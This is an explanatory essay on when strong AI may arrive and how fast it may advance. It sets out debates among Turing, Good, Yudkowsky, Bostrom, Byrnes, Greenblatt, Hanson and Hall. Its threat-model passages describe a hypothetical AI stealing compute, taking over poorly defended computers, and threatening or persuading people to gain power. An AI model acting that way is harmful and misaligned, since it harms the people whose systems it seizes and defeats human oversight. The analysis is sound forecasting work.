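# When strong AI will arrive and how fast: slow development, sudden emergence and the limits of forecasting

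## What the two scenarios are

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, from proving theorems to drafting contracts. People have argued about when and how it will arrive since the early days of electronic computers. The argument about how centers on two scenarios. In slow development, ability grows in visible steps over years, through training, teaching and use by many parties. In sudden emergence, one developer's system goes from unremarkable to far ahead of all others in days to months. Slow development gives governments, rival companies and the public time to watch what the systems do and correct mistakes, whereas in sudden emergence most of them would learn about the system's advance only after it had happened.

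### Strong AI as an ability

"Strong" here describes what a system can do, regardless of whether it experiences anything. The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used "strong AI" differently, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. That claim would still be open even if a machine passed every test of ability.

Most people in the field now speak of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, AGI means AI systems "generally smarter than humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Under one, a system need only do most economically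 valuable work at human level. Under a much more demanding one, "top-expert-dominating AI", it must match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another, "transformative AI", is defined only by its effects, as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

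### Four questions that people run together

Two people who seem to disagree about strong AI may be answering different questions. At least four are in play:

- When does strong AI first exist anywhere?
- How fast does ability grow after that? The usual name for this period is "takeoff": the stretch between AI of roughly human ability and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. Its length is the takeoff speed.
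- Does one developer have it, or do many?
- How soon does it change life outside the companies that build it?

On the last of these, Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably shifts productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The step from existence to wide use can be short, however, as ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different moments.

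Strong AI could arrive early or late, and its takeoff could be slow or fast, in any combination. If a company builds strong AI in 2028 and reaching superintelligence takes another ten years of expensive training, the arrival is early and the takeoff slow. Altman reports in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at OpenAI think this is the safest of the four combinations. An example of late arrival with fast takeoff would be strong AI that comes only in 2070 and multiplies its ability within a week, using all the computing hardware in the world by then.

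AI ability could also grow at a different pace from its effects on the outside world. It could improve rapidly inside a laboratory while the economy barely changes, which worries some people because outsiders would see so little of it. Or businesses could adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes anyway. Both fast and slow growth could involve one leading developer or several. Three companies with the same methods and similar chips might all begin rapid growth in the same month, or a single company with a government-backed monopoly might lead through twenty years of slow growth.

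Any arrival date is logically compatible with any speed of takeoff, but the two may still be correlated. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes that, for a given smoothness of takeoff, a later date looks strictly better, because it gives the same time during takeoff and more time before it. The case for an early date depends on the claim that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts early. Altman believes this partly because an early start would mean fewer idle chips onto which a new system could suddenly expand. Someone who doesn't think an early start makes slow takeoff more likely has no safety reason to want strong AI sooner.

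Slow development and sudden emergence each combine a claim about how fast strong AI will develop with a claim about how many developers will be involved. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

### Turing's child machine and his atomic pile

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), outlines both scenarios. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Doing well in a five-minute conversation falls well short of strong AI, but the paper closes with the hope that machines will eventually compete with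 people "in all purely intellectual fields".

Section 7, "Learning Machines", discusses how to build such a machine. Turing guessed that it would need no more than 10⁹ binary digits (a billion ones and zeros) of storage to play the game satisfactorily, and noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* holds about twice as much. The computer then working at Manchester stored about 165,000 digits, roughly a six-thousandth of his estimate, though he thought ten million practicable with the techniques of the day. He expected the obstacle to be writing the right program rather than engineering.

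Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and from this he estimated that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job if "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". Working every day of the year, the team would write 1.095 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50), enough for the billion binary digits the program needed, assuming his daily thousand were also binary digits. With 250 working days a year, they would write three-quarters of the billion.

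Turing proposed writing a program something like a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the child's brain resembled a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. He expected educating it to take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

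Turing saw that teaching by reward and punishment alone would be far too slow, because the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. At one yes-or-no signal a second, filling a store of 10⁹ digits would take more than thirty years. He therefore also wanted some form of language in which the teacher could give instructions.

This is a small-scale example of slow development, with repeated attempts, a long education and a teacher looking on. But Turing warned that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if the teacher can predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Gradual growth therefore gives onlookers time and a long record of behaviour, but they may still not understand the machine.

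The other scenario comes from the same section. Turing was answering the objection that a machine does only what people tell it to do, and he compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile (a nuclear reactor). The disturbance the neutron causes dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one it grows "until the whole pile is destroyed". He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical, and a single idea can set off a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine and left the question open. He described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

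Suppose that each idea in Turing's pile analogy sets off *k* further ideas on average. If *k* is below one, the total settles at 1/(1 − *k*), which is two ideas when *k* is 0.5 and a hundred when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above one, the total grows without limit. A small change in *k* near one therefore makes an enormous difference to the outcome, which is why the pile has become a natural picture of abrupt growth. But the speed of that growth also depends on how long each round of ideas takes. With *k* at 1.1, the number of new ideas per round doubles about every seven rounds. That is about a week if a round takes a day but seven years if a round takes a year, so a machine could be supercritical in Turing's sense and still develop slowly.

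### How developers train, release and copy a model

Today's AI owes much more to the child machine than to the sixty programmers. A model is a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Training adjusts these weights automatically, using data, feedback or practice, until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team that included more than a hundred independent experts, describes the stages roughly as follows.

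1. Developers collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other material.
2. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce its errors. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.
3. In post-training, developers refine the result with selected examples and with rewards and penalties for good and bad outputs. The reward may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check of whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct.
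4. Developers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web browser, filters for harmful content, or tools that let it carry out tasks by itself.
5. They put the system to use, either only among their own staff or with outside customers, and keep updating it.

Developing a leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs very little by comparison, because a trained model is a file of numbers. A company that wants a second copy only has to duplicate the file and find chips to run it on, whereas a medical school that wants a second surgeon has to train another person for years. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, adds that people could edit digital minds cheaply and that at least some kinds could share memories.

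Who can copy a model depends on how it is released. With a closed release, the developer keeps the model file and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the file, and the developer can't recall it. Developers can also obtain much of a model's ability without the file through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it helps others catch up but does not directly advance the best systems.

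Easy copying can therefore favor either scenario. It would let one developer turn a single strong system into as large a workforce as its chips allow, almost overnight, but it also makes a lead harder to keep once outsiders have access. A developer that uses its best system only internally gets the workforce and gives rivals much less to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that outsiders generally know little about such systems. The "visible steps" of slow development thus depend partly on what companies choose to release.

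### Recursive self-improvement and the speed of takeoff

A developer could use all those copies to do AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In one round, AI systems might propose changes to the training method, write the code, test the changes on small models and keep what works. The developer would then train a new model with those changes, and the new model would take over the research. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway version of this loop an "intelligence explosion".

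AI already helps with research. Sarma and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of a model it released in February 2026 as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". They are concerned with a higher threshold, the automation of all or nearly all of the research process.

Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on something like Turing's *k*. Bostrom expresses this as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reproduces: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies the effort itself, optimization power grows with its ability. Progress then accelerates if recalcitrance stays constant, but continues at a constant pace if recalcitrance doubles every time optimization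 power doubles.

Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The labels cause a lot of confusion because other people use "slow" for something much quicker. The researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Slow development fits a takeoff of several years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Sudden emergence covers his fast takeoff and the shorter end of his moderate one.

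The speed of development can also change along the way. In 2023 OpenAI called a gradual transition better than a sudden one, but expected that even a transition with a slow start would go "pretty quickly in the final stages". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company has since stopped expecting one dramatic moment and now treats AGI as a continuous process of small improvements. A slow start is compatible with both views, so it is weak evidence for either one over the other.

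### From the date to the speed

For a long time, most of the attention went to when strong AI would arrive. In her February 2026 essay *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra, who developed a widely used AI forecasting model, argues that much of the dispute has since moved to how fast things will change once it does. She recalls that a decade ago people debated whether AGI was more than a century away or might come within twenty years. Now even people who are fairly sceptical that AI threatens human survival often expect AGI within ten years, or five. She suspects they are still less worried than others because they expect little to happen after it arrives.

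Cotra proposes a question for comparing this expectation across people. If AI becomes able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who advance physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, how many years of progress will those fields then make in each calendar year, measured at their average pace over the last twenty years or so?

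She sketches three answers. In the fast view, AI speeds up AI research through software alone and produces vastly superhuman systems within months. Those systems then need only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the slow view, the feedback loop also has to include the physical side, such as chip factories, so growth is more gradual and its signs appear in the physical world earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. In the third view, there is no takeoff, and automated research makes progress modestly faster or merely keeps it from slowing down.

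Many policy decisions depend on which scenario is right. A country with a six-month lead in AI can probably impose its will on the rest if that lead turns into centuries in weapons technology, but it can't if the lead turns into only seven months. The case for slowing AI down is also stronger if development is sudden, because a pause of a year or two is worth far more to a society that would otherwise have to absorb a century of new technology in that time.

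On the fast view, the yardstick stays near one year of progress per year during the months that matter most, because AI systems are improving one another in software while physical technology hardly changes. It is therefore better for stating what people expect than for giving them warning. Cotra's account of who believes what is also her own impression, and she notes that differing definitions make the views harder to compare. People who give the earliest dates tend to mean a milder form of AGI, so the takeoff they expect looks longer than it would if everyone measured from the same level of ability.

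## The case for sudden emergence from one developer

An AI system's ability could rise very fast in two ways. The system might improve itself, with each improvement helping it find the next. Or a developer might discover an idea that everyone else has missed, and a system built on it might become extremely capable on existing computers. Neither is enough to put one developer far ahead, because several could go through the same rapid growth together. For that to happen, the idea has to stay secret, rivals have to fail to copy it in time, and the early lead has to grow.

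### Good's argument and the premise it needs

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

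But each machine can design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more able than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent more able, the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Ability never gets more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Good's definition doesn't guarantee the premise that rules this out, which is that a given increase in intelligence must produce a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers for this premise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

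Good also believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. The most developed recent case for sudden emergence, by Steven Byrnes, depends on a discovery of that kind.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a system designed to understand and rewrite its own program. People have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years, but they could never use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve the system it thinks with. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared the human case to collecting the interest on a bond, and the AI's to spending that interest on more bonds. He expected self-improvement either to peter out quickly or to go "FOOM", his word for an explosive rise, because a pace that people could follow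 would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

A commenter replied that no particular rate of compound growth separates slow from fast, since the rate can be anything. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by arguing that people can keep up with only a narrow range of possible speeds, and a machine has no particular reason to fall within it. But an AI's speed isn't drawn at random, which weakens his argument. People do all the early work on an AI at a human pace, as another commenter pointed out, and afterwards the system still relies on the human economy for its parts.

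In the 2013 report Yudkowsky returned to the atomic pile, which Turing had used as an analogy for ideas that set off further ideas. In the first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If all the neutrons had come immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

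Waiting for a new chip factory would slow AI self-improvement, much as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the first self-improving system rewrites its software and buys or steals time on other people's computers, and becomes far more capable before it needs a new factory. He argued from evolution that the returns could be large. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become drastically harder to improve as they got better. Yudkowsky called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution also selects genes, whereas AI researchers change training methods, and the two processes could run into difficulty at different points.

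Yudkowsky also considered two alternatives to an intelligence explosion. Returns might fall off so steeply that millions of copies of a genius would achieve only a little more than one copy would. Or AI might speed up the whole world economy without any single system mattering much, which was roughly the view he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. He favored the explosion but presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

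### Bostrom's ratio with numbers in it

Bostrom models the speed of self-improvement as the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving further, so progress accelerates only if effort grows faster than difficulty. Suppose a system climbs through a series of equal levels of ability. If each level doubles the effort and raises the difficulty by half, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each level instead raises the effort by half and doubles the difficulty, each takes a third longer than the one before.

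| | Effort doubles, difficulty grows by half | Difficulty doubles, effort grows by half |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Level 2 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Level 5 | 3.8 months | 38 months |
| Level 10 | 27 days | 13 years |
| All ten levels | 3.8 years | 50 years |

Even in the fast column, the first five levels take three years and the next five take less than nine months. Outsiders would see fairly ordinary progress for most of the period.

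The case for sudden emergence depends on the effort put into improving AI growing faster than the difficulty of improving it, and participants in the reading group on Bostrom's book thought he had not shown that it would. Bostrom argued that a human-level machine could quickly read the whole internet and buy more hardware. A critic in *Superintelligence 6* asked why its developers would not have already made these easy gains on the way to human level. *Superintelligence 6* also includes the complaint that one project could overtake the world only if its own contribution to AI research rivaled everyone else's combined, and that Bostrom did not estimate when this would happen.

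Another participant suggested that weaker systems may be unable to use those resources at all, just as someone who can't read gains nothing from a library. The gains would then arrive all at once when a system became able to use them. But the participant admitted that this doesn't explain why that ability would appear suddenly.

### An idea that everyone has missed

A missing idea would explain how strong AI could emerge suddenly from one developer. Yudkowsky suggested in *Hard Takeoff* that computing hardware was far ahead of AI theory, so getting the theory right could produce a sudden jump. According to *Tracing the steps*, a commentary on a later debate between him and Hanson, in 2011 he pictured "a brain in a box" in a basement, rewriting its own source code. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes a similar basement scenario that does not require the AI to rewrite its own code.

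Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, will never become superintelligent. He believes they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that someone will eventually discover. He cites the human brain as evidence that such a core can exist. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar repeating units, and he thinks it uses more or less one learning method throughout. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with that one brain design, which did not have to change for each new task.

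He then estimates how hard the remaining steps would be:

- **Compute.** He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a system of human ability and speed, with 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. He takes GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as the yardstick, which leaves 2 × 10²². Ten high-end chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish that in about 23 days.
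- **Research.** From the point at which the new method first looks relevant to strong AI, he expects superintelligence to need between zero and 30 person-years of further work. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years.
- **Warning.** The change from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would take two years at most. At the short end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week.

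The argument depends mostly on the research estimate, which Byrnes supports by comparing how systems learn. Language models get much of their ability quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks human knowledge then limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before the system could do anything that language models can't already do, and once it could reach human level, it could keep improving. More neurons, more speed and many cooperating copies would take it further.

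Most people who expect a fast takeoff think that improving AI is hard and getting harder, but that effort will grow faster than the difficulty, which would raise Bostrom's ratio. Byrnes instead expects improvement to be very easy after the discovery. If so, self-improvement would only shorten the end of an already brief period.

He imagines a machine that, when asked about a subject new to it, would read and experiment for a day and come back with more than expert knowledge. This is easier to believe for programming than for politics. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human experts and stresses that skill grows only where people get good feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would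 still have to wait for the same events. Sotala still found no firm lower limit on how long an AI would need to surpass people, and considered days or weeks plausible. This leaves sudden emergence possible but gives no reason to think it likely.

### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful and profitable idea. Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions rarely turn up many years after they became possible, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that researchers were confused for decades about how to reason about cause and effect, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These cases show that simple ideas can go unnoticed for years, though wheeled suitcases attracted far less money and talent than AI does now. Byrnes relies mainly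 on the example of the cortex, whose learning method nobody has explained despite decades of work.

Some people doubt that the cortex holds a secret that AI researchers have yet to find. A commenter on the essay cites Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several rival network designs now match the transformer, the design behind most language models, without clearly beating it. We would expect this if the gains came mostly from scale. But another commenter replied that these designs might also share a limitation, which a very different method could escape. The engineer Jacob Cannell (2023) argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that evolution searched the possible designs for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions, which AI researchers have since rediscovered.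 If he is right, a method thousands of times more efficient would have to be so unlike these solutions that both evolution and researchers missed it.

Language models might also find the missing idea before people do, which would make the discovery one more step in the automation of AI research. Byrnes expects them to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine or a programming library. He says he would not much mind being wrong, since he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. But if he is wrong, the discovery could come from a company running thousands of AI researchers on its own chips rather than from a small group.

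### Whether it would work badly first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised what he considers a much stronger objection in the comments on Byrnes's essay. He argues that someone will have a worse version of the idea before anyone has the complete one. Developers will combine that version with language models and run it on enormous amounts of compute, because it will first become useful at that scale. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

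Byrnes challenged believers in slow growth to name an obstacle that would let the new system do impressive work yet keep it from becoming superintelligent for hundreds of person-years. Greenblatt suggests that the obstacle would be inefficiency. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would need a good while to close that gap. Until they did, the available hardware would limit progress.

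Byrnes answered that early versions would exist but nobody would care about them, because language models have set the standard so high that a new method will look useless until it is almost finished. He doubts that developers could make it useful sooner by adding imitation, because copying what people say without understanding it might well get in the way of learning.

Another commenter argued from evolution, which works by small changes that must each be useful. If the brain's method evolved this way, it probably has many parts, perhaps twenty, each valuable alone, and a system with half of them would be a mediocre strong AI for some time. A further commenter objected that engineers who copy a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they fit the last piece, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually. Both could be right, because researchers need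 not rediscover the parts in the order evolution added them.

The history of Go partly supports each side. Once AlphaZero reached a skilled level, it became far better than any human with little extra research. But Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman took 30 to 300 times more compute, and he notes that computers took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go. Byrnes compares language models to the decent but limited Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt accepts the comparison but concludes that language models would automate a large share of human work before the new method arrived, so the world would not be taken by surprise in the way Byrnes describes.

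Greenblatt is more convincing about what developers are likely to do, since they have strong reasons to try half-finished ideas at scale and combine them with whatever already works. Byrnes could still be right if the idea does nothing until it is nearly complete. We can't tell from the brain whether that is so, because the brain is an example of only the finished product.

### Staying ahead alone

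Hanson tested the idea of a lasting lead with an imaginary company called UberTool, which secretly develops tools that improve one another until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their 2008 exchange, Hanson says the inventor Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

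Yudkowsky replied that the key factor is how quickly a competitor can turn its output into new resources or a better design for itself. He thought human brains had enough of this feedback to take over the world, but Engelbart's team did not. Hanson saw no reason to expect more of this feedback from AIs than from human teams with good tools. The Engelbart case can't settle the disagreement, because his tools did not change the people who used them. It does show how much depends on whether quality comes from a few crucial choices or thousands of small ones, which Hanson listed among the factors that let one competitor get far ahead.

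Secrecy would be hard to maintain in Byrnes's scenario. He expects the discovery to grow out of small-scale experiments by researchers who publish their papers and code, so rivals would already know most of the background. A simple idea is also easy to pass on. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models. However, Byrnes expects the developer to have superintelligence before releasing any product based on the new method, so rivals could not learn from its outputs, and the developer would only have to keep the secret through the final stretch of work.

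Low cost also makes copying easier. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. Whether any of them catches up depends on how long the final stage of development takes. If it takes 30 person-years, a team of fifteen would need two years. A rival that learned the idea halfway through and put sixty people on it could finish first, if the work can be divided among that many people. If a single training run of a few weeks is enough, a one-month head start may be decisive.

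Even a developer that gets ahead has to build on its lead. Suppose two developers follow the same path a month apart. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 6 per cent better. If it doubles every three days, the leader is about a thousand times better. In both cases the follower will reach the same point a month later, unless the leader uses that month to stop it or to seize something it needs. Byrnes thinks a leading AI could do this by taking over poorly defended computers, using them to take over more, and exploiting many other opportunities to gain power that people and weaker AIs had missed. He doubts that a few intermediate stages would prevent this, because at least one step would still be large enough for the new AI to overpower everything that came before. He doesn't estimate how large such a step has to be, which makes this the hardest part of his case to test.

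A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that a system far ahead in thinking would still depend on power stations, chip supplies and the people who maintain them, at least for the first year or so. Byrnes answered that it could earn or steal money and hire, persuade or threaten people into doing what it needed. The commenter accepted that this might work but expected it to take time, as Stalin's rise to power did. A few months of dependence would give outsiders some chance to respond, if they had noticed anything by then.

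### What expensive training runs change

The size of current training runs weakens the case for explosive self-improvement. In 2008 a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that an AI's program would be short and already well optimised, and that the mind would be a mass of learned connections. This describes today's models well. An AI could rewrite a training program in seconds, but it might then need weeks of training to produce a better mind.

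Cannell estimated the length of that delay. He thought that training a human-level system takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that all the world's high-end AI chips, then fewer than a million, could do about 10²⁶ in a day. If human level takes 10²⁶ operations and each further step takes ten times as many as the last, the next step alone would occupy every one of those chips for about ten days. If human level takes close to 10²⁴, a system with the same chips could get perhaps three steps above it in a week. He thought it unlikely that anyone could get that many chips, because he guessed that only about a tenth were available to rent. The world has more chips now than in 2023, so these times are shorter. Cannell's limit also does not apply to gains a system could find without a new training run, such as better software tools.

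Byrnes's route avoids the limit only if his compute estimate is right. Cannell's estimates are 50 to 5,000 times higher than Byrnes's, although both are based on the brain. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and that this much training would cost about $200,000 in 2025. Many small groups could afford that, but most of them could not afford the top of Cannell's range, which would cost about $67 million at the same price per operation.

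Greenblatt also counts investment in AI as evidence. People who expected slow development predicted that investment would be huge before strong AI arrived, while the basement scenario gave no reason to expect this. He treats this as favouring slow development by about two to one, so someone who had been 90 per cent sure of the basement scenario should now be about 82 per cent sure. He gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less than the equivalent of 32 leading data-centre chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. He finds sudden jumps in general more plausible, giving roughly a 10 per cent chance to one worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

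Large training runs provide much less evidence about whether a better method exists. They show how much compute the present method uses, and Byrnes claims that another would need far less. Greenblatt gives only about a 30 per cent chance that developers will reach superintelligence basically by scaling up language models, so he too takes a change of method seriously. If someone did discover a better method, a company that had already built data centres for language models could apply it at once on a scale that no small team could match. Its rivals would need similar data centres to keep up if the new method still required a lot of compute. The spending that makes a breakthrough by a lone small team less likely could therefore make a sudden lead by one large company more dangerous.

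## The case for slow development through training and education

A new design can help a machine learn faster, but the machine still has to do the learning. People who expect slow development think this takes years and involves many parties. They give four largely independent reasons: a lone learner tends to get stuck, useful knowledge comes in countless small pieces, weaker versions of a valuable technology reach the market first, and many tasks give no quick sign of success or failure.

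### A lone learner gets stuck

By the 2000s many AI researchers regarded the idea of unlimited self-improvement as a known mistake, the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, weighed this view against Turing's plan to educate a child machine. For half a century researchers had built programs that they hoped would learn and improve themselves, but the programs had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to succeeding. They seemed to work well at first, but then they also stopped improving.

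Hall discussed why this might happen to any learner. To learn quickly, a system needs strong assumptions about what kind of pattern to look for. Those assumptions also restrict what it can find, so it may settle on an answer that beats every similar answer but is far from the best one. People get stuck this way too. A scientist with unlimited time could still become too set in his ways to accept an idea like continental drift. Science keeps progressing because scientists start from different assumptions, and sooner or later somebody's assumptions fit the facts.

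Hall rejected the bootstrap fallacy because science is a learning system with no apparent upper limit. But he thought a runaway process would require a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, not just one machine of ordinary human intelligence. He noted that people take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, and that even a complete theory of the mind would take years to turn into software. He concluded that any takeoff would be slower than people might imagine.

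Some of Hall's forecasts now look wrong. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming is now one of the things AI does best. A developer can also easily assemble a community by running thousands of copies of a model. But those copies all had the same training, so they probably share the same blind spots, and a thousand of them may be more like one very productive scientist than a university. Developers could add variety by training several different models or telling copies to work from opposing assumptions, but nobody knows how much variety is enough. Hall's argument is a reason to expect some delay, but we can't use it to estimate how long the delay would be.

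### Knowledge in small pieces

Eurisko's failure also influenced Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Lenat concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so he started a project called Cyc to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson admired Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions, quotes Hanson summarizing Lenat's lesson as "architecture is overrated".

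AI Impacts, a research group, summarises Hanson's broader view that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. He expects intelligence to improve as living things and industries do, through many small changes, even though academics often reduce a subject to a simple essence. He also reads the research on human uniqueness as evidence for several modest improvements to the brain. If he is right, most discoveries improve one tool among thousands, so nobody gets far ahead by making a single discovery.

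Hanson also argued from history. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he observed that a set of tools sometimes improves in a burst, as each tool helps people improve the next, but that such bursts usually end quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The gains from major transitions also became less lopsided over time. One early form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, whereas farming and industry left far more winners. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors. But farmers still displaced hunters, so the losers can lose nearly everything even in a less lopsided transition.

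Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. Developers trained their models on raw text instead. One reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that on Hanson's view deep learning should not have worked at all, because each skill would need its own engineering. That seems a little harsh, since Hanson accepted that other designs might well work better than Cyc. He was right that a capable system has to know an enormous amount, but models absorbed most of it from existing text through one general training method, without anyone entering it by hand.

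This weakens the argument that AI will have many builders because it needs many pieces of knowledge. Millions of people wrote the text, but one company can train a single model on all of it. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes an oligopoly forming among two or maybe three laboratories that have the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

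Hanson's picture fits the later stages of training better. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes how the firm Mechanize makes practice environments for leading models. Each environment takes one engineer about a week and is meant to correct a single observed failure. Reed also quotes Zhengdong Wang's remark that developers used to get "bundles of capabilities" each time they scaled up, but now have to work for each capability. As long as that lasts, progress will come roughly one skill at a time, but it could speed up a great deal if AI systems learned to build good environments themselves.

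### Weaker versions reach the market first

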